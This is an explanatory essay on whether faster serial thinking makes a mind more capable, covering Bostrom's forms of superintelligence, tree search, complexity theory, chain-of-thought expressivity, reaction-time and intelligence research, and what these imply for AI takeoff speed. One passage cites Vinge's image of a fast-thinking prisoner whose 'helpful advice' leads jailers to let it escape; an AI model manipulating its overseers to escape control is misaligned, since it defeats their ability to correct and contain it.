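# Does faster serial thinking make a mind more capable? The evidence, and what it implies for AI takeoff

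## What serial speed is and why forecasts depend on it

Serial speed is the number of steps a system completes per unit of time when each step needs the result of the one before. It matters in computing because some programs run no faster when more processors share the work. It also matters in forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) because electronic components are much faster than biological ones. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while a modern processor completes about two billion clock cycles. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom puts this gap at seven orders of magnitude. The gap is likely to grow, because Anders Sandberg's review *There is plenty of time at the bottom* (2018) found that computers were still far from the physical limits on processing speed.

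A machine that reasoned as people do might therefore reason thousands of times faster, and it would finish its work sooner. It is less clear whether it could also do more than people can, or whether ability comes mainly from better ways of seeing a problem and better methods for solving it. Forecasts of how fast AI will improve depend a good deal on the answer.

### One fast worker and a hundred slow ones

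Suppose a job, such as a long calculation by hand, has 100 steps, and each step needs the result of the one before. A fast worker does one step a minute, while each of 100 slow workers takes 100 minutes per step. When all the slow workers are busy, together they also average one step a minute, so the two workforces have the same throughput, which is the total work done per unit of time. But on this job only one slow worker can work at a time, while the other 99 wait for the result. The fast worker finishes in 100 minutes, and the slow team takes 10,000 minutes, or just under a week of working around the clock.

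Latency is the time one step, or one answer, takes from start to finish. The fast worker's latency is a minute per step and 100 minutes for the job. In AI, the slow workers correspond to parallel copies, instances of a system working at the same time. Extra copies raise throughput and do nothing for the latency of a dependent chain, so a team of 1,000 slow workers would still take the week. Other kinds of work treat the slow team more kindly:

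| Work | One fast worker | 100 slow workers |
|---|---|---|
| One job of 100 dependent steps | 100 minutes | 10,000 minutes |
| One job of 100 independent steps | 100 minutes | 100 minutes |
| 100 separate jobs, each of 100 dependent steps | 10,000 minutes, with the first result after 100 | 10,000 minutes, with no result before then |

At equal throughput, the slow team can match the fast worker on some tasks but never beat it. *Superintelligence 5*, a set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's book, likewise argues that a fast system can do at least as well as a comparable group at anything the group can do. The notes suggest that groups might be an exception when they combine different knowledge and approaches, but set this aside because a single fast system could try varied approaches one after another. That reply works only for approaches the fast system would think of. The comparison also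 assumes equal throughput. If copies are cheap and speed is expensive, the choice may be between one fast worker and ten thousand slow ones, and the better option then depends on how much of the work consists of long chains of steps that must be done in order.

### What extra speed might buy

A faster system can reach the same answer sooner. It can reach a better answer by a fixed deadline, if it has a use for the extra steps. It can also learn more per calendar year, because solving more problems gives it more results to learn from.

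Suppose someone whose mind runs at 100 times the normal speed sits a six-hour mathematics exam. To them, the exam lasts 600 hours, or 25 days. They might write the same answers they would have written at normal speed and leave in under four minutes with the same mark. Or they might spend the 25 days checking proofs and trying other approaches, which may raise their mark. After a year of such days, they may also be a better mathematician. Finishing early is convenient and sometimes very valuable, but only the higher mark and the lasting improvement bear on capability, meaning what a system can solve.

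In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) assumes that speed and intelligence are conceptually independent, so that an increase in speed "with no other relevant changes" is not an increase in intelligence. This assumption simplifies his argument but leaves open whether a faster mind would make better decisions in practice.

In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the computer scientist Marcus Hutter comes closer to that practical question by imagining an agent interacting with an environment. If both speed up at the same rate, their interaction stays the same. If only the environment speeds up, the agent gets more information per action and has less time to think about it. If only the agent speeds up, it can think longer about each observation, which should lead to better decisions, though Hutter suspects that thinking longer about a limited amount of information eventually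 stops helping.

Hutter also asks whether the faster of two programs that behave identically is more intelligent. He leaves the question open, but points out that many AI programs are "anytime algorithms", which produce better results the more computation they get. Running such a program faster improves the results it reaches by a deadline, whereas a program that computes one fixed thing and stops only finishes sooner. Hutter concludes that the boundary between speed and intelligence is hard to draw. That seems right, and it is a good reason to discuss measured performance instead of "intelligence" where possible.

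### Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

Bostrom uses "superintelligence" for intellects that greatly outperform the best current human minds across many very general domains. He distinguishes speed, collective and quality superintelligence.

Nick Bostrom defines a speed superintelligence as a system that can do "all that a human intellect can do, but much ...", where "much" means several orders of magnitude. His simplest example is a whole brain emulation, a program that reproduces a brain's workings closely enough to behave as the brain would. At 10,000 times human speed, it could read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon, though presumably only one that needs no laboratory work. At a million times human speed, it could do roughly a millennium of intellectual work in a working day, since eight hours multiplied by a million is a little over 900 years.

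To such a mind, the outside world would seem almost to stop. In Bostrom's example, a mind running at 10,000 times human speed watches a dropped teacup fall towards the carpet over several hours, with time to order a replacement, read a couple of scientific papers and take a nap. Several hours is an overestimate, since a cup falls a metre in a little under half a second, which the fast mind would experience as about an hour and a quarter. Long distances would also cause noticeable delays. Light travels roughly a million times faster than a jet plane, so to a mind sped up a million times, sending a signal across the globe would seem to take as long as the flight does to a human passenger. Bostrom therefore expects very fast minds that work together to move into the same building.

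A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance, across many very general domains, vastly exceeds that of any current system. Bostrom imagines a planet with today's communication technology and a million times Earth's population. If one person in 10 billion is a Newton or an Einstein, 700,000 of them would be alive there at once. Collectives do best on problems that break into parts that people can solve in parallel and check separately.

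Bostrom defines a quality superintelligence as one that is "at least as fast as a human mind and vastly qualitatively smarter". He admits that this notion is murky and explains it by comparison. Elephants and whales probably have more raw computing power than people do, yet they lack complex language and can make only limited plans. People with congenital amusia cannot recognise a simple tune, though their minds are otherwise mostly normal. Bostrom attributes both deficits to missing specialised circuitry. These comparisons are good evidence that some differences in ability have little to do with speed. They are much weaker evidence about what a large speedup would do for a mind that already has the human circuitry because, as Bostrom notes, nobody has experience of human-level minds that differ significantly in clock speed.

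Bostrom is cautious about ranking the three forms of superintelligence. Other things being equal, he expects speed superintelligence to excel at long series of steps that must happen in order. He considers quality superintelligence the most capable "in some vague sense", because it could solve problems that the others could not, in practice, solve directly. He thinks any of the three could eventually build the other two. He also thinks that some problems would yield to a quality superintelligence, "and perhaps" to a speed superintelligence, but not to a loose crowd of ordinary minds. Most of the dispute about serial speed is over whether speed would be enough to solve such problems. In an earlier essay for the website Edge, Bostrom had suggested that better architectures and learning algorithms might matter even more than processing power and memory.

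### Representation, and a test of what speed is worth

A representation is the way a system encodes a situation and its knowledge of that situation. The representation determines how much one step accomplishes. Adding the numbers from 1 to 100 in order takes 99 additions, each of which depends on the running total. Someone who sees the numbers as 50 pairs that each add up to 101 needs only one multiplication. To keep up, a person adding in order would have to work about 100 times faster, or about a million times faster for the numbers from 1 to a million.

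Human vision is a less artificial example. Bostrom estimates that anything the brain does in under a second can use little more than a hundred sequential operations, and perhaps only a few dozen. Yet a person can turn two flat patterns of light into a room full of recognisable objects at a glance, because the brain has dedicated, massively parallel machinery for the job. Textbook geometry takes far less computation but feels much harder, because people have to do it with general-purpose thought.

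Simple comparisons between fast and slow systems are hard to interpret because speed tends to improve along with knowledge and methods. A new chess program usually has better methods than an old one as well as a faster computer, and a quick student has often read more than a slow one. A fair test holds knowledge and methods fixed, changes only speed, and measures whether performance rises. If it does, speed increases capability on that task, and the size of the rise shows by how much. If it doesn't, speed only produces answers sooner. A system that learns gains knowledge during the test, so the test should instead hold fixed what the system knows at the start and how it learns.

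With programs the test is easy to run. Hutter treats speeding up an agent as equivalent to slowing down its environment, so as long as the problem stands still, doubling a program's time has the same effect as doubling its speed. This makes two kinds of experiment informative:

- Games at time odds, in which one side gets a stated multiple of the other's thinking time.
- Experiments with test-time compute, the computation a model spends on answering a question as opposed to the computation that went into training it. These bear on serial speed only when the extra computation runs in sequence. A model that drafts a hundred answers side by side is a test of parallel copies.

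People are harder to test. Drugs, ageing and practice can all change mental speed, but they are likely to change attention, memory or knowledge too.

How much speed helps also depends on the task. A program that already plays noughts and crosses perfectly would finish its games sooner on a faster processor, but it wouldn't play any better. Chess also has a perfect strategy, but searching every line to the end of the game is infeasible, so extra speed can still help. Sometimes the limit is the mind rather than the task, as in the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge's thought experiment of a dog's mind running at very high speed.

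### Correlation, g and Elo ratings

Most evidence about mental speed in people comes as correlations. A correlation coefficient, written r, runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two quantities follow a straight-line relationship. Its square gives the shared variance, which is the proportion of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line prediction from the other accounts for. A correlation of 0.3 means 9% shared variance, 0.5 means 25%, and about 0.7 means half.

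Psychologists often measure speed as simple reaction time, the time to respond to a single expected signal, or choice reaction time, the time to pick the right response among several. Shorter times mean greater speed, so if faster people are more able, reaction time correlates negatively with ability. That correlation could arise because speed raises ability, because ability helps people respond quickly, or because something else, such as general health, affects both. The correlation also covers only the range of speeds found among people, which is tiny compared with a factor of 10,000.

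These studies usually measure ability as general intelligence, or g. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and the English psychologist Charles Spearman proposed in 1904 that a single general factor explains the pattern. Researchers extract g with factor analysis, a method for explaining many correlated scores with a few unobserved variables. g typically accounts for 40 to 50% of the differences between people on a given cognitive test, and IQ scores are used to estimate it. But g is a statistical summary, and psychologists know little about what produces the correlations it summarises. It also measures people only relative to one another, so it can't be used to say that one mind is twice as able as another.

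Game programs allow a cleaner measurement. The Elo system, which the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo devised, turns the difference between two players' ratings into an expected score. In its common form, if player A has rating R_A and player B has rating R_B, A's expected score per game is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. Equal ratings give 50%. A lead of 100 points gives about 64%, 200 points about 76% and 400 points about 91%. If a program plays a copy of itself that has half the time and scores 64%, the doubling was worth about 100 points. Elo ratings hold only within the pool of players who produced them, though, and they measure success against opponents, so they give no direct reading of how close anyone's play is to perfect.

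### Why the value of speed changes takeoff forecasts

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and forecasters disagree about how long it would last. Bostrom calls a takeoff slow if it takes decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months or years, and fast if it takes minutes, hours or days. He expresses the rate of improvement as the skilled effort going into a system divided by the system's "recalcitrance", roughly how much effort each improvement takes. Once AI systems do AI research, their speed contributes to that effort. The most extreme argument from speed, which Chalmers traces to a 1985 article by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, supposes that computing speed doubles with every two years of the researchers' working time. If the researchers themselves run on those computers, the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, the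 next takes six months, and infinitely many fit into four years. Physical limits rule out infinitely many doublings, but far fewer would still be dramatic, and the argument doesn't require the researchers to become any cleverer. A tenfold speedup could be worth more than ten times the staff if faster researchers also reach better ideas by a given date, but it is worth far less if they mostly reach the same ideas sooner and then wait. The writer Kevin Kelly takes roughly the latter view. According to *Superintelligence 6*, from the same reading group, he expects progress to stall quickly on slower processes however fast thought becomes. Language models already write far faster than people do, so forecasters have to put some value on speed, even if they simply count a model that works at ten times human speed as ten ordinary researchers.

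## What theory says extra sequential steps can do

In theory, a slow computer with enough memory can do anything that a better computer can. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described a machine that works through a tape of symbols by fixed rules, and showed that one such machine can imitate any other if its tape holds a description of the other machine. Ordinary computers can do the same within the limits of their memory, and so can a patient person with a pencil and unlimited paper. If the mind is computable, as Hutter assumes, that person could carry out by hand every step of a much cleverer mind's thinking and reach the same conclusions. On this argument, a difference in quality between minds amounts to a difference in speed, and enough extra speed would make up for it.

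### How large the slowdown can be

Hutter cites estimates that the brain performs 10^15 to 10^16 operations a second. Even at the lower estimate, a person doing one operation a second by hand would need about 32 million years to imitate one second of thought. A millionfold speed-up would cut that to about 32 years.

The imitator also needs the other mind's program. A person following someone else's rules only carries out the steps, and the cleverness is in the rules. Without those rules, the person must use their own methods, and the gap between a good method and a poor one often grows with the size of the problem. Suppose a good method takes n³ steps on a problem of size n, while a poor one tries all 2^n possibilities. At n = 20, the good method takes 8,000 steps and the poor one takes about a million. At n = 100, the good method takes a million steps and the poor one takes about 10^30.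 A millionfold speed-up lets the poor method handle problems only 20 units larger in the same time, because 2^20 is about a million.

In his 2012 reply to critics, Chalmers argued that intelligence doesn't follow computational class, since a single class contains an enormous range of intelligence, from mice to Einstein. He was answering Selmer Bringsjord, who had argued that ordinary computers could never produce superintelligence because they cannot create a machine of a higher computational class. Universality likewise shows only that two systems belong to the same class, so we can infer very little from it about how they compare in practice.

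### Looking ahead in a game

Tree search makes the arithmetic concrete. A game program considers each of its possible moves, then each reply, then each reply to that. If every position offers b options, looking d levels ahead produces b^d final positions. Suppose the program becomes S times faster and has the same time to think. It can now examine S times as many positions, so it gains k extra levels, where b^k = S. Taking logarithms gives

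k = log S / log b

A chess position typically has about 35 legal moves, and each level is one move by one player. The table shows how many extra levels a speed-up adds at different values of b.

| Speed-up | b = 35 | b = 6 | b = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 0.6 | 1.3 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 times | 1.9 | 3.9 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 times | 3.9 | 7.7 | 20 |

At b = 35, a program that runs a million times faster can search about two moves further for each side. A program would have to run about 10^31 times faster to gain 20 levels from speed alone.

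A better method can do much more. Alpha-beta pruning, a standard technique, skips any branch that cannot change the final choice. If the program examines the best moves first, it needs to look at only about the square root of the full number of final positions, as if b were 6 instead of 35. Eight levels deep, that means about 3 million positions instead of 2.3 trillion, roughly 750,000 times fewer, and the program still picks an equally good move. The reduction also grows with depth, whereas a faster processor multiplies speed by the same amount at every depth. Real programs don't order their moves perfectly, so they get a smaller reduction. They can also discard moves that merely look bad, which lowers b further but risks missing a good move.

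The formula counts levels of search, but how much each level adds to playing strength has to be measured in matches. The formula applies, at least roughly, to parallel copies as well as to serial speed, since different processors can search different branches. Pruning makes the work somewhat more serial, because a program often needs the result from one branch to know whether it can skip the next.

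### The fast dog

A program that searches a game tree already knows the rules and can recognise a win, but a mind that lacks the relevant ideas may gain nothing from more steps. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, imagined running a dog's mind at very high speed and asked, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" He clearly doubted it, and used the thought experiment to separate "weak superhumanity", a human-equivalent mind running faster, from "strong superhumanity", which he found hard to describe but thought profoundly different. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) summarises Walsh's blunter version from 2016, that however fast a dog thinks, it will never beat a decent human at chess.

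The intuition is persuasive because an old dog knows more than a puppy, but mostly about the same sorts of things. Still, no dog has had a thousand years to think, and the outcome depends on details the thought experiment leaves open, such as how much the dog remembers and how it learns. A dog that forgets most of what it learned in the previous decade keeps starting again, and speeding it up only makes it start again sooner. But if it could keep improving its own ways of learning, a thousand years might take it a long way. Evolution turned much simpler animals into people without foresight, but it did so by changing their brains, which is closer to Vinge's aside that a dog mind "cleverly rewired" before the speed-up might be a different matter.

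The most serious obstacle is probably representation. A dog has no concept of a legal chess move, so it has no tree of moves to search, and it is hard to see how repeating its existing mental steps would give it that concept. Hutter similarly argues that humans are more intelligent than dogs, and dogs more intelligent than worms, and that the difference is not just speed.

None of this contradicts universality. A universal machine has to follow whatever program it is given, and a dog can't do that. A person can, and can also write things down and invent new notation. The dog example therefore shows that speed is not enough for every mind, but it is weak evidence about a fast human. Vinge thought that fast humans would be formidable. He argued that a prisoner who thought a million times faster than the jailers would, after some years of subjective time, come up with "helpful advice" that led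 to an escape.

### Problems that have to be done in order

Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, can help identify problems on which a fast mind would beat a large team. The class P contains the problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. The class NC contains the problems in P that parallel machines can solve in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the logarithm of the input's size, using a number of processors that grows no faster than a fixed power of the size itself. Addition is one of the problems in NC. To add 1,024 numbers, one worker needs 1,023 additions in a row, but 512 workers can add the numbers in pairs, then keep adding the results in pairs, and finish in 10 rounds.

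Some problems in P seem hard to speed up this way. A problem in P is P-complete if every other problem in P can be translated into it by a fast parallel procedure, so a fast parallel method for one P-complete problem would give fast parallel methods for all of P. The standard example is the circuit value problem, which is to find the output of a given network of logic gates on given inputs. The obvious method computes each gate's output once its inputs are known. A team could halve the time by starting the second half of the calculation from every possible halfway state while the first half is still running. But if that state contains 20 bits, this takes about a million workers, and each further bit doubles the number.

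Theorists widely believe that NC is smaller than P, which would make P-complete problems inherently serial. Even then, a parallel method might reduce a chain of a million steps to a thousand, which would help greatly in practice. The belief rules out only a reduction to something like the logarithm of the number of steps.

The belief that NC is smaller than P is also unproven. In Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), the theorist Lance Fortnow discusses Anthropic's proof of an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP and writes that it provides no technique for separating the traditional complexity classes. His post also gives a good example of work that is less serial than it looks. The usual way to compute a determinant, a number that summarises a square grid of numbers, is to eliminate one column after another, but a circuit can compute it in a number of layers that grows only as the square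 of the logarithm of the grid's size. Respected conjectures about difficulty can also fail. Aaronson (2026) reported in October that an OpenAI model had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how slowly any program must solve certain logic puzzles. The new method still takes nearly exponential time, so the practical lesson is modest, but the result is a reason for some caution about the belief that NC is smaller than P.

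Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025), in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, apply these ideas to machine learning. They propose that progress on many important problems, including reasoning, decision-making and modelling physical systems, requires more serial computation, not just more parallel computation. They illustrate this with Sudoku. Solvers can fill many blanks in an easy puzzle independently, but in a hard one each blank depends on others, so extra solvers help much less even if the total work is the same.

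Their more rigorous examples come from systems that change step by step. Rule 110 is a row of cells that updates according to eight simple rules, yet it can carry out any computation, so predicting its state far in the future is P-complete. Colliding billiard balls can also act as a computer, so simulating them accurately is inherently serial in general. Liu and colleagues use this to explain a weakness of video generators. Predicting the next frame is easy for a model that keeps track of every object's position and motion. If it loses track of a ball that rolled behind a sofa, it has to replay everything since the ball was last visible, a long chain of steps that a better representation would have avoided.

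The case is weaker for mathematical questions. Liu and colleagues note that the quantities in a school word problem can form a network, each calculated from earlier ones, which resembles a P-complete problem. But P-completeness describes what happens as problems grow without limit, and most school problems need only a few steps. They also acknowledge that their argument as a whole concerns the worst case. A parallel method may handle most cases that arise in practice, or find an approximate answer that is good enough. For problems harder than P, such as searches that grow exponentially, they accept that the amount of computation matters more than whether it is done in sequence.

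### What a transformer gains from writing out its steps

Language models allow a precise test of what sequential steps add. Most are transformers, neural networks that pass their input through the same number of layers however long the problem is. Each layer processes the whole input at once. Earlier research showed that a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in a small class called TC⁰, roughly those that a circuit of fixed depth and reasonable size can solve. A chain of thought, in which the model writes intermediate text before it answers, gives it more steps.

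Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much this helps, depending on how the number of written steps grows with the length n of the input:

| Written steps | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log n | At most slightly more, and only problems that need very little memory |
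| Proportional to n | Every task that a machine with a fixed number of states can do |
| A fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P |

In the proof, a transformer imitates one step of a Turing machine with each token, or unit of text, that it writes. The token records the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote on its tape and the direction it moved. To take the next step, the transformer adds up all the earlier moves to find the machine's current position, looks back for the last symbol written there and applies the machine's rules. Because the text serves as the machine's memory, the layers only have to compute one step at a time.

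For example, tracking the order of five cups through a long series of shuffles requires only 120 states, one for each possible order. Under standard conjectures, a transformer of fixed depth cannot do this for a series of unlimited length if it answers immediately, but it can if it writes down the order after each shuffle. A team could also split up the work by combining the shuffles in pairs, as it could to add a long list of numbers, so the task isn't inherently serial. The limit on a fixed-depth transformer is therefore much tighter than the limit on parallel machines in general. Some of what chain of thought provides could also come from adding layers as the problems get longer.

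*Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) summarises a finding by Li and colleagues that chain of thought lets constant-depth transformers solve inherently serial problems that would otherwise need proportionally more layers. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports that a transformer with an unlimited chain of thought can simulate any Turing machine, and that researchers have proved minimum chain lengths for solving various natural problems.

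In all these results, extra sequential steps let a fixed design solve more problems. A faster model benefits only if it uses its speed to write a longer chain before the deadline. Merrill and Sabharwal assume small changes to the standard transformer and an idealised form of attention, the mechanism by which the model looks back at earlier text. They show that suitable internal settings exist, but they don't show that training would find them. They also note that running a large model for a polynomial number of steps is probably impractical.

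Not every sequence of steps helps. Diffusion models, which many image generators use, start with random noise and remove it gradually. Liu and colleagues prove that if the network removing the noise is limited to TC⁰, the whole process stays within TC⁰ even with unlimited steps. The process converges so quickly that a fixed number of steps gets close to the final answer, and a fixed number of passes through a fixed-depth network still has fixed depth. The theorem assumes a well-trained model and an output whose complexity doesn't grow with the problem. It fits experience with some tasks, such as estimating distances from images, where 100 steps do little better than five.

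### Speed explosions and intelligence explosions

Chalmers distinguishes the speed explosion that Solomonoff described from an intelligence explosion, in which smarter machines design still smarter ones. He thinks either could happen without the other, but that they would work especially well together. In his example, each machine spends two years of its own working time designing a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent. After ten generations, slightly less than four calendar years have passed, and the latest machine is 1,024 times as fast as the first and about 2.6 times as intelligent. Without the gains in speed, the same gain in intelligence would have taken 20 years. Speed affects only when the improvements arrive in this example, because Chalmers fixes how much intelligence each generation adds.

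He also explains why a brain emulation might produce the first explosion without the second. Beyond a certain point, emulating a brain more accurately doesn't make it more intelligent, so any further gain would have to come from elsewhere. Emulations on fast hardware could still help find another route to greater intelligence, or researchers could modify the emulations themselves.

Hutter argues that the inhabitants of a uniformly sped-up virtual world would notice a speed explosion only by looking outside, where everything would appear to slow down. He also suggests that if intelligence has an upper limit and humans are already near it, outsiders could record a fast society, replay it in slow motion and understand what they saw. He thinks humans are probably not that close to the limit. Still, the idea helps distinguish speed from quality, since slow motion would make a merely faster mind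 intelligible but might not help with a qualitatively better one.

Hutter also sees a limit to what anytime algorithms gain from extra computation. In simple settings, some of them would eventually find the best possible answer, but on more realistic problems, which usually involve learning, many stop improving before they find it.

Chalmers thinks that speed and numbers could make a system much more capable even if better algorithms ran out. He imagines a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years, which is about 160 million times the speed of the whole team. He thinks this being would be at least as far beyond people as people are beyond dogs. He accepts Hutter's point about the blurred boundary and suggests distinguishing faster processing from better algorithms instead. Which of them counts as greater intelligence is then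 a matter of definition. This distinction is also unclear when a better algorithm reaches the same answer in fewer steps, as alpha-beta pruning does.

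## Reaction time and intelligence: what the correlations show

People with quicker reactions tend to score somewhat higher on intelligence tests. Francis Galton looked for this link around the turn of the twentieth century in data from more than 10,000 people, but his measurements were too unreliable to reveal it, according to *The relationship between mental speed and mental abilities* (Schubert, 2016). Later researchers with better equipment have found it many times. They still disagree about whether speed makes people more able, and the size of the link depends a good deal on how they measure speed and ability.

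### How psychologists measure mental speed

*The relationship between intelligence and reaction time varies with age* (Der and Deary, 2017) measured simple and choice reaction time with a portable device that had a small screen and five buttons. In the simple test, people rested a finger on the middle button and pressed it whenever a zero appeared, for 20 trials after some practice. In the choice test, they rested two fingers of each hand on the other four buttons and pressed the one that matched the digit on the screen, for 40 trials. The wait before each digit varied randomly between one and three seconds, so it was hard to anticipate.

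Reaction time mixes the speeds of several processes, including seeing the signal, deciding and moving a finger. In the 1860s, Frans Donders reasoned that if a harder task adds one mental step to an easier one, the difference in reaction time is the duration of that step. Der and Deary's 30-year-olds averaged 290 milliseconds on the simple test and 539 on the choice test, so by this reasoning choosing took about 249 milliseconds. But when Schubert recorded the brain activity of 40 people doing three tasks of this kind, the harder versions of all three changed several components of the brain's response, which suggests that they did more than add a single step.

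Inspection time doesn't include the time a person takes to move or answer. Two vertical lines of clearly different lengths appear briefly before a mask covers them, and the person says which was longer. In *Faster, Smarter, and More Attentive*, Tsukahara, Mashburn and colleagues (2025) first showed the lines for 750 milliseconds, then shortened the display after each correct answer and lengthened it by three times as much after each mistake. The display settles at the duration where the person is right about 75% of the time, which is their inspection time. In older versions, some people noticed that the shorter line seemed to move when the mask appeared and used this as a clue, so Tsukahara and colleagues redesigned the lines to prevent it.

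### Reaction times and test scores in Scotland

Der and Deary tested 2,196 people from the Glasgow area in three narrow age groups. The sample was broadly representative of the local population, whereas many earlier studies had tested students, who vary less in ability. The table gives average reaction times and their correlations (r) with scores on an intelligence test.

| Age | People | Simple reaction time | r | Four-choice reaction time | r |
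|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 714 | 290 ms | −0.27 | 539 ms | −0.44 |
| 50 | 813 | 318 ms | −0.30 | 623 ms | −0.47 |
| 69 | 669 | 354 ms | −0.32 | 729 ms | −0.53 |

Simple reaction time shares 7 to 10% of its variance with intelligence test scores, and choice reaction time shares 19 to 28%. The difference is partly because the simple reaction time test is less reliable. When people repeat it, their two results correlate at 0.67, compared with 0.92 for the choice test. But correcting for this would strengthen the correlation between simple reaction time and intelligence at age 30 only to about −0.33, or 11% of variance, so choice reaction time seems to have more in common with what the intelligence test measures.

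The relation between simple reaction time and test scores is steeper at low scores. Low scorers vary widely in speed, while high scorers cluster nearer about 200 milliseconds, and hardly anyone can react faster than that. Simple reaction time is therefore a poor predictor of score differences among high scorers. The relation for choice reaction time is much closer to linear.

Combining people of different ages can make the link look stronger than it is. When Der and Deary pooled all three age groups, the correlation for choice reaction time was −0.58, stronger than in any single group, because older people were slower and scored lower. After they adjusted for age, it weakened to −0.49.

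A more basic problem is that the intelligence test rewards speed directly. It has 65 questions, including mental arithmetic, vocabulary, series and analogies, and a limit of 10 minutes, or just over nine seconds per question. The 30-year-olds averaged 39 correct answers, with a standard deviation of 10. Their choice reaction times had a standard deviation of 72 milliseconds, about 13% of the average. Given the correlation of −0.44, someone 72 milliseconds faster would typically get 4.4 more answers right. A person who needed 13% less time for every question, but was otherwise no better at answering them, would get through 15% more questions in 10 minutes and gain about six correct answers. The time limit alone could therefore account for the whole correlation, if reaction time tracks thinking time exactly and the extra questions are no harder than the rest. Neither assumption is likely to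 hold fully, but the calculation suggests that the time limit could explain much of the correlation.

Untimed tests are a better measure of what people can solve. *Learning how network structure shapes decision-making for bio-inspired computing* (Schirner, Deco and Ritter, 2023) analysed data from 1,176 young adults who worked through increasingly hard visual puzzles at their own pace. The number they solved had correlations of only 0.16 and 0.23 with their scores on two separate speed tests. These speed tests differed from the Scottish ones, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that speed is less closely related to ability when ability is measured without a time limit.

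### Reviews, inspection time and brain responses

*Intelligence and speed of information-processing* (Sheppard and Vernon, 2008) reviewed 172 studies with 53,542 participants. The average correlation between times on mental speed tests and ability was −0.24, or about 6% shared variance. The correlation generally got stronger as the speed tests became more complex, from −0.22 for simple reaction time to about −0.4 for a choice among eight responses. *Mene Mene Tekel Upharsin* (Schmitz and Wilhelm, 2019) describes a more recent meta-analysis that found the same trend with weaker correlations, −0.18 for one possible signal and −0.28 for four.

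Der and Deary's correlations are larger than these, and their sample is much better than most. Among the adult samples in Sheppard and Vernon's review, the median size was only 73 people, and the correlations ranged from −0.61 to slightly above zero. *How robust is the relationship between neural processing speed and cognitive abilities?* (Schubert, Löffler and colleagues, 2023) reports that studies combining many reaction time tasks also find a stronger link, with 20 to 50% shared variance. Averaging over tasks removes some of the noise and some of the effect of skills specific to each task.

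Inspection time once looked like a much better predictor. In 1976 Ted Nettelbeck and a colleague reported correlations of about −0.9 with part of a standard IQ test, which would have suggested that general intelligence was almost the same thing as perceptual speed. Tsukahara and colleagues explain that small samples with an artificially wide range of ability had probably inflated these results. Later meta-analyses put the correlation at about −0.3, or −0.5 after correcting for problems such as measurement error. That is still high for a single simple task, but Nettelbeck (2001), in *Correlation between inspection time and psychometric abilities*, concluded that the evidence no longer supported the idea that inspection time measures the speed of a single mechanism.

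Researchers have also studied the speed of brain responses, using electrodes on the scalp to record the sequence of electrical peaks that follows when a person sees a signal. Peaks in roughly the first fifth of a second mostly reflect perception, while later ones reflect processes such as evaluating the signal and updating memory. Schubert measured the timing of these peaks in three tasks and used a statistical model to estimate how strongly it would correlate with g if the measurements contained no error. The correlation was −0.89 for the later peaks, so these came sooner in more intelligent people, and their timing shared about 80% of its variance with g. For the earlier peaks it was +0.33, so more intelligent people were, if anything, slower at the start.

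Schubert and colleagues repeated the study with 148 new participants and concluded that the earlier figure of −0.89 was probably an overestimate. They processed the recordings in many reasonable ways, and the correlation with the later peaks ranged from −0.49 to −0.78 (24 to 61% shared variance) depending on the method. Even −0.49 is large for this field, but these correlations are for an estimated quantity with measurement error removed. About half of the variation in the actual timings was measurement error.

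### Why faster people might score higher

The psychologist Arthur Jensen argued that speed is a cause of general intelligence. As Schubert describes Jensen's theory, people store intermediate results in a short-term memory that fades quickly. Someone who thinks faster can use those results before they fade, and so can solve problems that a slower person cannot. In a related theory, attention alternates between working on a problem and refreshing memories, so working faster leaves more time for refreshing.

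If either theory is right, thinking faster lets people solve problems they otherwise couldn't, even without a time limit. But the advantage comes from thinking quickly relative to how quickly memory fades. A brain emulation that ran 1,000 times faster would presumably also forget 1,000 times faster, so it would lose the same intermediate results at the same point in the problem. It would gain this advantage only if its designers sped up its thinking but not its forgetting. People can get some of the same benefit by taking notes.

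Several findings don't fit well with the idea that basic speed is the main cause. The simplest tests have the weakest correlations with ability, though we might expect them to measure basic speed best. Schmitz and Wilhelm consider this a challenge to the theory. Schubert didn't find that the early peaks in the brain's response came sooner in more intelligent people, as they should if those people's brains ran faster at every stage. Nicotine has also sped up people's mental processing without raising their intelligence scores.

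A shared cause could explain the correlation even if speed itself doesn't make people more intelligent. Schubert and Frischkorn (2020), in *Neurocognitive Psychometrics of Intelligence*, favour an explanation based on the organisation of brain networks. White matter, the tissue that connects brain regions, carries signals faster when its fibres are thicker and better insulated. Denser fibres also carry more information at once. Quick reactions might therefore indicate a well-connected brain that has other advantages too. Reaction time also strongly predicts how long people live, which fits the idea that it partly reflects general health.

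Sheppard and Vernon found that shared genetic influences account for much of the correlation between speed and IQ, but the same genes could affect both separately or affect IQ through speed. Schubert and Frischkorn cite studies that followed children over time and found that better white matter led to faster processing, then to a larger working memory and finally to better reasoning. These studies support a causal role for speed during development, although another aspect of brain maturation could produce the same sequence.

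Tsukahara and colleagues think the common factor is attention. In their study of 293 young adults, differences in attention control statistically accounted for the link between inspection time and fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. People with poor inspection times also lost accuracy more quickly when they had to concentrate for several seconds. Other speed measures did not predict this loss. They also describe a small earlier experiment that supports their view. When 25 people had to concentrate mainly on repeating speech they heard, the more intelligent ones did worse at judging the lines, presumably because they kept their attention on the speech better.

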